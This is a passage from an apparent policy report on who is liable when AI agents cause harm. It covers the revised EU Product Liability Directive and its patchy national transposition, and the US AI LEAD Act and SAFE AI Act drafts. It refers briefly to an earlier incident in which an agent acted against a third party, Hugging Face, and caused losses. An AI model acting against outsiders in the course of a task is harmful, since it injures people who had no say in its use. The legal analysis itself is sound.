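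The rules are only partly strict. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so judges will still have to decide how safely an agent should behave. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. In most cases, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so liability still depends partly on what was foreseeable.

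Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover its losses. The EU had planned a separate law on AI liability, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

Each member state must also write the directive into its own law, and many started late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Britain is considering similar rules, but its Law Commission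 doesn't expect to publish a final report until late 2027.

### Bills in the US Congress

No federal law in the United States yet settles who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed treating AI systems as products in their AI LEAD Act, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The bill would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and users liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

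The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with agents that act against outsiders. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would require the leading developers to produce safety plans and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states pass stronger laws.

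By 4 December the outline had become a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses this draft, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on how the final text defines "unintended", a company in Hugging Face's position might not have to argue about whether anyone could have foreseen the attack. The rule would protect people who had no say in how the agent was used, and the case for strict liability is strongest for them.

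Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it in the next Congress.
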